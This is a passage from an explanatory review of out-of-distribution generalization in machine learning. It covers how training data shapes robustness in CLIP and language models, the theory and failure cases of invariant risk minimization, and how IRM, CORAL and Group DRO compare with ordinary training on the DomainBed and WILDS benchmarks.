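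Photographs did help somewhat with renditions. Networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, although each added rendition helped much more than an added photograph. The two studies together also suggest that unseen combinations are easier than unseen styles. CLIP lost about 5 points on sketches when its training data included many sketches but none that closely matched the test images, and about 22 points on renditions when its training data included almost no renditions. The comparison is rough because the studies used different training and test sets.

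### Training text and test loss in language models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked a similar question about language models in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected 200 to 800 training checkpoints for each configuration. They fitted the shifted power law by first estimating the lowest reachable losses from how each loss fell with more compute, then fitting the other two constants. They then changed one design choice, retrained, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

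Besides the training text, architecture, size and training settings, the experiments varied the tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) a model reads, and the length of text a model reads at once. Neither moved the curve nearly as much as the training text did. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Llama, unlike Mamba, is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. FineWeb-Edu is web text selected for educational content, C4 is more general web text, and The Pile is a mixture of sources. Lower losses are better.

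| Training text | Model | General text, average loss | Test answers, average loss | MMLU answers, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 had the same average loss on general text, but their average losses on the test answers differed by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba while keeping the same training text changed the average test loss by at most 0.16. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

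At least two thirds of FineWeb-Edu's test advantage over C4 comes from one of the five tests, MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The C4 models did slightly better on two others, which test everyday common sense, so training text that is good for one shift may be poor for another. Educational text probably helps because it resembles exam questions, much as renditions in the training data help CLIP with renditions.

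Other choices had some effect. Some publicly available models that shared weights between their input and output layers did not fall on the usual curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that the sharing was the cause. They also cite work in which adding layers gradually during training changed the relation. Their own models were small by current standards, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation.

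### Follow-up work in 2026

In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' losses on thousands of small batches of text. They trained the models, which had 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters, using six optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight updates. After 10,000 steps, the losses of a model trained with Muon and one trained with Adam differed by about 0.07, and the difference was nearly the same on every batch.

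Such a uniform difference would help explain why a single curve can hold for different training methods. If one model's loss is lower than another's by the same amount on every piece of text, its average loss is lower by that amount on any test made from such text, so neither model's training method gives it an extra advantage on particular tests.

Zhang and colleagues used a concordance score to measure how uniform the differences were. The score is 1 when two models' losses differ only by a constant. For models trained with different optimizers, it rose above 0.95 after about 2,000 steps. It also stayed high for several changes to the architecture and when they halved the model's width, but not when they cut the width to a twelfth. When one model learned from web text and the other from scientific papers or program code, the score never reached 0.95, even with the same optimizer.

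Models trained on web text had highly concordant losses on other web text, less concordant losses on scientific papers and code, and no clear concordance on random token sequences. Differences in architecture may therefore matter more on data far from the training text, where predicting OOD performance would be most useful.

Downstream performance also provides some evidence against the rule that equal data and equal loss give equal abilities. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and the other with 256 narrow ones. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the downstream tests, though this is only one pair of models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this rule the perplexity-capability correspondence and base part of their method on it without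 testing it thoroughly.

Even if training data are the main cause of robustness, it remains unclear which property of the data matters. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested one candidate, epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model with limited computing power can extract from data. They estimate it as the area between the training-loss curve and the final loss. The area is small for repetitive text, because the loss falls at once, and for random noise, because the loss never falls. It is large for text with a lot of learnable structure, because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

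Across five models, each trained on one of the five largest sources in The Pile, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests, but with only five points the p-value was 0.05. Choosing training data by epiplexity raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters slightly, from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing selection method. Su and colleagues also found that training only on general web text beat that existing method on The Pile. Web text may contain more learnable structure, or it may just cover more of the material on the tests.

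### What counts as out-of-distribution for a web-trained model

For a network trained on LAION, ImageNet-Sketch is closer to a minority domain of the training data than to OOD data, so the network may score well because it has seen sketches before rather than because it can handle new styles. Shi and colleagues list this as one limitation of their own measure, because it is unclear whether the usual OOD test sets are still OOD when the training set is very large.

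One response is to treat distance from the training data as a matter of degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) did this by scoring individual images for similarity to the training data, and the scores track accuracy well. But the scores come from a CLIP network that was trained on web data, and they reflect only the closest match. A sketch of a dog can be far from every training image even when the training set contains thousands of sketches and thousands of images of dogs.

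Researchers can also test the role of training data by removing a domain from it, as in the experiment with natural images. This gives the clearest evidence because they know what the network has not seen. But it requires control of the training data, enough computing power to retrain the network, and a domain with recognizable boundaries. The boundaries were uncertain even for renditions, as a quarter of LAION was ambiguous at the classifiers' ordinary settings. The domain is hard to define for ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that one network happened to misclassify.

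For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the training data nor the means to retrain. They can test a model on examples created after its training ended, which rules out exact copies in the training data, but these examples may still resemble the ones it was trained on. Private or specialized data, such as scans from a new type of medical device, are more likely to be unfamiliar.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to sort drawings found on the web can rely on CLIP's measured accuracy on drawings, whatever its source. But a score on public sketches is poor evidence of how accuracy will change on images from a new device, if the network has never seen that kind of data.

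## Invariant risk minimization

Developers can't always train on data that resemble a new domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to use the differences between training domains to identify which relations are likely to hold there. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and much of the later theory responds to it.

### Relations that hold in every domain

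"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photos of cows show green pasture and most photos of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by classifying the landscape, and then fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in photos from one country stand on grass, and 90% in photos from another, the difference suggests that the relation between grass and cows is unstable, whereas the shape of a cow predicts the label equally well in both countries. Ordinary training (ERM) pools the photos and so discards the information about how the two countries differ.

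Arjovsky and colleagues connect stability with causation. If a mechanism really produces the label, it should keep working when other parts of the situation change. A relation that holds in every training domain is therefore more likely to be causal, and more likely to hold in the next domain. They illustrate this with three variables:

X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

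The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, and its effect, X₂. In the first training domain v is 10, and in the second it is 20. The best linear prediction from both variables is 0.09·X₁ + 0.91·X₂ in the first domain and 0.05·X₁ + 0.95·X₂ in the second. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ in both. Using X₂ gives smaller errors in training, but the errors can become arbitrarily large in a new domain where X₂ behaves differently.

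The idea goes back to invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2016. It fits a regression on each subset of the measured variables in every domain and looks for a subset whose regression errors have the same distribution in all domains. This requires individually meaningful variables, which pixels are not. The number of subsets also doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million with 20 variables. The method would also reject the correct answer in the example, because the errors of the regression on X₁ have a variance of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. IRM instead learns its own features and requires only that the best prediction from them be the same in every domain.

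### The objective and its practical version

IRM splits a predictor into a part Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in domain e. The objective is:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier gives a lower loss on the features Φ than w does.

The sum is the ERM objective with equal weight on each domain, and IRM adds the constraint. If Φ includes the landscape, the best classifier relies on it more heavily in the country where 90% of cows stand on grass than in the one where 80% do. No single w is then best in both, so the constraint rules out these features. Features that ignore the input can satisfy the constraint, but they predict badly, which increases the sum.

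This problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version called IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the entire predictor, and w is only a number that multiplies its output. The term Rᵉ(Φ) is the predictor's loss in domain e, so minimizing it favors accurate predictions. The gradient ∇w measures how quickly that loss would change if w moved away from 1, so it is zero when scaling the predictor's outputs up or down would not lower the loss. λ sets the weight of the gradient penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM, and as λ grows, the penalty approaches a strict constraint.

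Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors and convex losses, a single fixed number used as the classifier is as good as a longer list of weights for detecting violations of the invariance constraint. The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard set of handwritten digits in three steps:

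1. They gave each image a provisional label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. They coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, but used the wrong colour with a probability of 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test domain.

The shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in all three domains. Colour predicts it with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training domains but only 10% in the test domain. A network that minimizes its average training loss should follow colour, since colour is usually right when it conflicts with shape in the training data.

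| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal classifier using only shape | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy was slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, presumably because the network memorized some of the images. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test domain.

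A simplified calculation shows how the penalty produces this result. Let the label, shape and colour each be +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The gradient in a domain is then the average of (Φ − Y)·Φ. A predictor that outputs 0.7 times the colour has a gradient of 0.07 in the domain where colour is right 80% of the time, because it is overconfident there, and −0.07 in the other domain, where it is underconfident. A predictor that outputs 0.5 times the shape has a gradient of zero in both. The colour predictor has the lower total loss, 0.51 against 0.75, but it also has a penalty of 0.0098·λ. The shape predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective once λ is above about 25.

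The published comparison favoured IRM more than it should have because of how λ and other settings were chosen. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings in the original experiment were selected partly by accuracy in the test domain, while ERM's were arbitrary. They repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings, using squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the run that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training domains had a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero, so a developer who used that objective to choose a model, without test data, would have chosen a poor one.

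### The number of training domains

The theory behind IRM is strongest for linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that if the input has d dimensions and the learned features have rank r (roughly, r independent features), a predictor that is invariant across about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training domains is invariant across all domains. For 100 dimensions and rank 10, the formula gives 100 training domains.

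In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a simpler, exact threshold for classification. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input mixes two sets of normally distributed features. The invariant features have mean y·μ_c in every domain. The d_e environmental features have mean y·μₑ, where μₑ varies by domain, so their relation to the label can weaken or reverse. Each domain has unlimited data.

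If the input is a linear mixture of the invariant and environmental features, and the number of training domains E is greater than d_e, the best solution to the IRM problem uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is at most d_e and the vectors μₑ are linearly independent, the best solution always uses some environmental features.

For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. For examples with label +1, their means are 2 and 1 in one training domain and 1 and 2 in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both domains, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. The sum therefore meets IRM's invariance condition, and IRM uses it because it improves prediction. In a new domain where the means are −1 and −2, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training domain would show that the sum is not invariant,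 unless its two means also added up to 3.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and make fewer training errors than the ideal invariant predictor. This can happen only if the environmental features predict the label strongly enough, and it is more likely when the number of training environments, E, is far below the dimension of the environmental features, d_e.

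Colored MNIST has two training domains and one spurious feature, so it has enough domains to meet the threshold, although it doesn't fit the linear model exactly. Real datasets probably have too few domains. Camelyon17, for example, has only three training hospitals, but their slides can differ in far more than two ways.

### Failure far from the training data

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that seems invariant in training but is not. They draw a ball around the environmental features of each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls but, like an ERM predictor, uses every feature outside them.

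The quality of this disguise depends on the number of environmental features and on a number ε > 1 that sets the size of the balls. When the environmental features have variance 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most:

p = exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

The IRM penalty shrinks in proportion to p². With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million, so the penalty is practically zero, and an ordinary dataset might contain no examples showing that the predictor is not invariant.

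A test domain is far enough away if its environmental mean is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e from every training mean and from the negative of every training mean. The predictor then agrees with ERM on all but a share q of the test data:

q = 2E/(√π·δ)·exp(−δ²)

With five training domains and δ = 3, q is about 0.02%. The required distance is then 44, whereas a typical example lies about 10 from the mean of its own domain. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus q.

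The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. Training might not find it, and there is no obvious reason a network would learn balls of this kind. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, so the features can in effect memorize them. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a nonlinear predictor with low loss and a penalty near zero will stay invariant far from its training data, where IRM was supposed to improve on ERM.

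### Predictors that pass the test without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues identify a problem that adding training domains does not solve. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit differs from the label in 10% of examples in every domain. The colour bit differs from the label in 20% of examples in one training domain, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. The table gives the expected loss (half the squared error) of the best predictor under each objective.

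| Objective | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Full IRM uses only shape, as intended, but IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does. The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 when shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1. In both training domains, 0.96 is slightly too high and 0.29 is too low. Scaling all outputs up or down can't correct both errors, and their effects on the gradient cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero.

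The full definition of invariance is stricter and requires the average label for each predictor output to be the same in every domain. Here, inputs with an output of 0.29 have an average label of 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other. Test inputs with an output of 0.96 have an average label of zero.

IRMv1 would learn the same predictor if we added any number of training domains in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time. In this example, though, the failure affects only confidence. Shape is the stronger signal, so all three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time in the test domain.

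The effect was also weaker in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, as the two-bit model does.

Limited data are another difficulty, because in a finite sample the measured relation between shape and label differs slightly between domains even if the true relation is the same. A strict constraint then rules out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the probabilities in a similar example by at most half a percentage point, and the only predictor that satisfied the strict version of the IRMv1 constraint was the one that always outputs zero. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage spurious features but small enough not to penalize sampling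 noise, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

They also show that almost any two training domains are enough for full IRM to identify all the invariant predictors, provided that the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities in each domain are analytic functions of some underlying parameters. The behaviour of an analytic function in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation could change direction just outside the range of the training domains.

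### Where IRM has a provable advantage

Whether IRM can beat ERM depends on how the spurious correlation arises. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need. Under covariate shift, where the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same, both methods approach the same correct predictor if the training domains cover the full range of inputs. IRM has no advantage in this case because both methods also need about the same number of examples.

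The result is different when the label influences a feature, as when the experimenter colours a digit according to its label, or when a hidden common cause (a confounder) influences both. ERM then keeps relying on the spurious feature even with unlimited data. But for linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets within a distance √ε of the ideal predictor, with a number of examples that grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The guarantee also requires the number of training domains to grow as nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial. For a quadratic relation among 100 variables, that is on the order of 10,000 domains.

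They tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST. In one, the labels had no noise, and the correlation with colour came from choosing which coloured images to include. IRM and ERM performed similarly on it. IRM did much better on the other three, in which colour depended on the label, on a confounder or on both. Even so, its error in the confounder version was 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

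The noise-free version is probably closest to most image datasets, because people usually label a photo by looking at the object and ignoring the background. The favourable cases are more like an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) found that IRM can perform much worse when the spurious correlation in the training data is very strong. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that methods that help when a correlation changes tend to do poorly when the test domain has entirely new features, as when a model trained on cartoons is tested on sketches.

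*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies domains that differ in how common the invariant features are. For example, smoking may raise the risk of lung cancer equally at every hospital, although some hospitals see more smokers. In this setting, IRM finds the right predictor with unlimited data but does poorly with limited data. The paper's method reweights the examples so that the invariant features have the same distribution in each pair of domains, then requires the weighted losses to match. In a linear regression model, it provably ignores all spurious features if there are more training domains than spurious dimensions, a threshold like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM.

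### Adding an information bottleneck

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) explains why invariance may not be enough when the labels are clean. It calls invariant features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative because colour also carries information about the label noise.

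Suppose shape and colour are each 0 or 1 in the training domains, and the label always equals the shape. A linear classifier that gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.5 makes no mistakes in any training domain. Because no classifier can make fewer errors, this one satisfies the invariance constraint for any number of training domains. But if the colour value in a new domain is −5, it misclassifies an example with label 1.

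An information bottleneck favours features that carry as little information about the input as the task allows. Here it removes the weight on colour, because colour is not needed to predict the label. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, under certain restrictions on the shift, combining the bottleneck with the invariance constraint works in linear classification for both fully and partially informative features.

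One restriction is that the invariant features in the new domain must stay within the range seen in training. Without it, no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification, because rules that fit the training data perfectly may disagree outside that range. Linear regression doesn't need this restriction, which is one reason its guarantees look more encouraging than the results for image classifiers.

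### Whether the features or the last layer are at fault

All these methods assume that ERM learns the wrong features. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested this assumption on several DomainBed datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on data from all domains, including the test domain. They call this cheating, although they measured accuracy on held-out examples.

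Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods. In most cases it was close to that of a network trained entirely on all domains, though on a few domains it was about 5 points lower. The same method did not work reliably on the features of a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned on the training domains, so the large number of features does not explain the result.

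The experiment shows that ERM features contain enough information for a good classifier in the new domain, but not how to find that classifier without labels from that domain. Features that encode both the shape and the colour of a digit would give the same result, even though a last layer trained on the original domains would still rely on colour. If a developer can label a few examples from the new domain, retraining the last layer may be enough.

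For cases without such labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE), which keeps the ERM features and aligns the domains before training the last layer. It rescales the features in each domain so that their variance is 1 in every direction, and requires the classifier to give all classes equal probability at each domain's mean feature vector. For an unseen domain, it uses the average of the training domains' adjustments.

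Under the assumed model of distribution shift, DARE has the lowest possible worst-case loss over test domains that may differ in any way along directions in which the training domains already vary, but only to a limited extent along new ones. In experiments, DARE matched or beat earlier methods. Several of those earlier methods had done worse than ERM when used to train the whole network, but often beat it when used to train only the last layer on frozen features. Invariance penalties may therefore be more useful for choosing a classifier than for learning features.

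### Conditions for success with few domains

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why pushing for invariance can do harm when there are few training domains. It separates conditions that any successful predictor must meet from conditions that guarantee success. The analysis assumes that data from each training domain is unlimited and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal features.

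Their goal is a predictor that is optimal in every possible domain, so it must at least be optimal in every training domain. That becomes sufficient if one of the following also holds:

- The features depend only on the causes of the label.
- The training domains cover every combination of causal and spurious features.
- The predictor stays optimal under every transformation of the input that leaves the causal features unchanged.

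A handful of domains is not enough to check whether the features depend only on causes, and covering every combination is usually unrealistic. Methods that encourage invariance may also violate another necessary condition, that the features keep all the information the input contains about the causal features. For example, a method that makes the features look alike across hospitals may remove a sign of disease because it is more common at one of them.

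Vuong and colleagues argue that this is why invariance methods have not consistently beaten ERM on benchmarks, and that combining several networks works better because it helps preserve the necessary information. They propose aligning the domains only within subspaces of the features, and report that this method did better in all their experiments.

However, their theory does not cover the original Colored MNIST. The best shape-only classifier on that dataset is right 75% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, so the shape-only classifier isn't optimal in either. The analysis applies when the causal features are fully informative, but IRM's clearest advantage over ERM comes when they are not.

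## Invariance methods against ordinary training on DomainBed and WILDS

IRM has succeeded most clearly on data such as Colored MNIST, where researchers added the spurious correlation. The DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks tested it on more realistic data, alongside other methods that use domain labels during training. Ordinary training (ERM) did about as well as any of these methods on DomainBed and usually better on WILDS.

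### CORAL and Group DRO

Besides IRM, most of these comparisons include CORAL and Group DRO. CORAL, which Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko published in 2016, tries to make a network's internal features look alike in every domain by adding a penalty to the average loss:

minimize average loss + λ · Σ (‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²)

The sum runs over pairs of training domains. For each domain, m is the mean of the features and C is their covariance matrix. If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's, a feature that measures pinkness has a higher mean there, and the penalty pushes the network to drop it. Unlike IRM's penalty, CORAL's does not depend on how the features relate to the labels.

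Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst training domain:

minimize max_d R_d

Here R_d is the average loss in training domain d. In practice, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of the domains with the highest loss. If the test data mix the training domains in shares q(d), the expected loss is Σ q(d)·R_d, which can't exceed the largest R_d, so the method protects against any change in the domains' proportions. A new domain is usually not a mixture of the old ones, so the bound does not cover it.

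### Nine algorithms under equal conditions

For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. MMD, DANN and C-DANN match features across domains, as CORAL does. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, and MLDG repeatedly simulates a shift to a new domain during training.

Every algorithm started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 (or a smaller network for the handwritten digits) and used the same data augmentation. Each algorithm was tried with 20 random hyperparameter settings per held-out domain. Because an algorithm could win through a lucky search, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

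The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains, in percent, for three ways of selecting a model.

| Algorithm | Selected on training domains | Leave-one-domain-out | Selected on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
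| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection method. These scores, and all other DomainBed scores from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in this section, come from the first version of their study, released in July 2020. The version published in 2021 covers more algorithms and also found that none beat ERM by more than 1%, as quoted by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*.

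When models are selected on the training domains, most of IRM's one-point deficit against ERM comes from DomainNet, which has 345 object classes in six styles. IRM scored 35.7% there and ERM 41.2%. On wildlife photographs, IRM was slightly ahead, at 47.9% against 47.2%.

ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, which contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, ERM scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit the larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. Most earlier work on PACS used the smaller ResNet-18, so this result is weak evidence about the older algorithms themselves, and the comparison under equal conditions is better evidence.

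### Selecting a model without the test domain

Each random search produces 20 candidate networks, and a developer has to pick one. In ordinary machine learning, held-out data from the same distribution settle the choice, but in domain generalization nobody has data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- **Training-domain validation:** hold out 20% of each training domain and pick the network with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. This makes sense if the new domain resembles the old ones.
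- **Leave-one-domain-out:** for each hyperparameter setting, train once without each training domain, and measure accuracy on the missing one. Then retrain the best setting on all the training domains. This treats the domains as random draws from one population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation:** pick the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. A real developer couldn't do this, but it gives an idea of what better selection might achieve. Each algorithm got only 20 looks at these examples, one per setting, and training always ran for a fixed number of steps.

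On Colored MNIST, the choice decides whether IRM appears to work.

| Selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

A rough calculation accounts for the scores near 52%. DomainBed uses each of the three domains once as the test domain. When the test domain is the one with reversed colours, a network that follows colour gets about 85% on the validation data and 10% on the test. A network that uses only shape would do far better on the test, but it gets at most 75% on the validation data, so the developer rejects it. In the other two cases, the training data include the reversed domain, so colour is unreliable and the network learns to use shape, which gives up to 75% on the test. The average of 10, 75 and 75 is about 53%.

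Training may therefore produce a good IRM network that is then discarded because model selection uses validation data from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation is worse on this dataset because setting aside one of the three domains for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare.

Colored MNIST also distorts the averages over all seven datasets. With test-domain selection, IRM's average is slightly above ERM's, but it falls about 1.8 points below when Colored MNIST is excluded. MMD's lead under leave-one-domain-out selection also disappears without Colored MNIST. Better selection would therefore have let IRM beat ERM on Colored MNIST, but not on average across the other six datasets.

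Selecting networks on the test domain also helped ERM, raising its accuracy on the wildlife photographs from 47.2% to 52.7%. No other algorithm beat ERM by nearly that much on this dataset under any of the three selection methods, so the selection method mattered more here than the training algorithm.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to select a model. They also ask researchers to disclose any use of the test domain for model selection, and not to compare the resulting scores with those of baselines tuned without the test domain.

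### Ten datasets from applications

As a compromise, Koh and colleagues selected models for WILDS on a separate OOD validation set, whose domains appear in neither the training nor the test data. For the wildlife task, for instance, the validation photos come from a third set of cameras. This is more realistic than using the test domain, but it requires labelled data from extra domains.

Koh and colleagues also tried to separate the loss caused by a shift from the difficulty of the test data. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, for example, and a detector will miss more wheat heads in the dense regions whatever its training data. A fair comparison therefore keeps the test data fixed. Where they had enough labelled examples from the test domains, they moved some into the training set, retrained, and tested on the rest. On a task with microscope images of cells, this gave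 39.8% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for a network that had not seen the test batches. The lower score was therefore not due only to the test batches being hard. For other tasks, they took the ID score from held-out data from the training domains, a random split, or the average over all groups.

Higher is better in every column of the table. Most scores are accuracies in percent, but the species task uses macro F1, the molecule task uses average precision, and the wealth task uses a correlation. For comments, land use, wealth and reviews, the OOD score measures performance on the worst or nearly the worst group.

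| Task | Domains | ERM, ID | ERM, OOD | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour detection | Hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | Experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Toxic comments | Demographic groups | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
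| Land use | Years and regions | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth of an area | Countries, town or country | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | Reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Program code | Repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

On the tenth task, wheat detection, Koh and colleagues tested only Group DRO against ERM, and it scored 47.9 against 51.2.

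Outside the toxic-comment task, IRM and Group DRO did worse than ERM on every task they were tested on, and CORAL beat ERM only on the wildlife-camera task, by 1.8 points. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, and scores on the tumour task varied by 6 to 8 points between runs of the same method. But the gaps between IRM and ERM on the wildlife, cell and molecule tasks are far too large to be due to chance.

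### Upweighting a known group

The exception is CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the demographic group where it was least accurate. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

That group is a minority in the training data, so its mistakes hardly affect the average loss. If a group supplies 5% of the comments, halving its loss lowers the average only as much as cutting everyone else's loss by about 3%, assuming both start at the same level. Group DRO gives the group's loss more weight. Because the network already has examples from the group, this is enough to make it fit them better.

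CORAL and IRM gained about ten points on the same task, but Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to sampling that overrepresented the minority group during training. Plain resampling may therefore provide most of the benefit.

Group DRO cannot upweight an unseen hospital, because the training set contains no examples from it. It can give more weight to the hardest training hospitals, but that helps only if the new hospital is difficult for similar reasons. On the tumour task, Group DRO scored slightly below ERM.

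### Later re-evaluations

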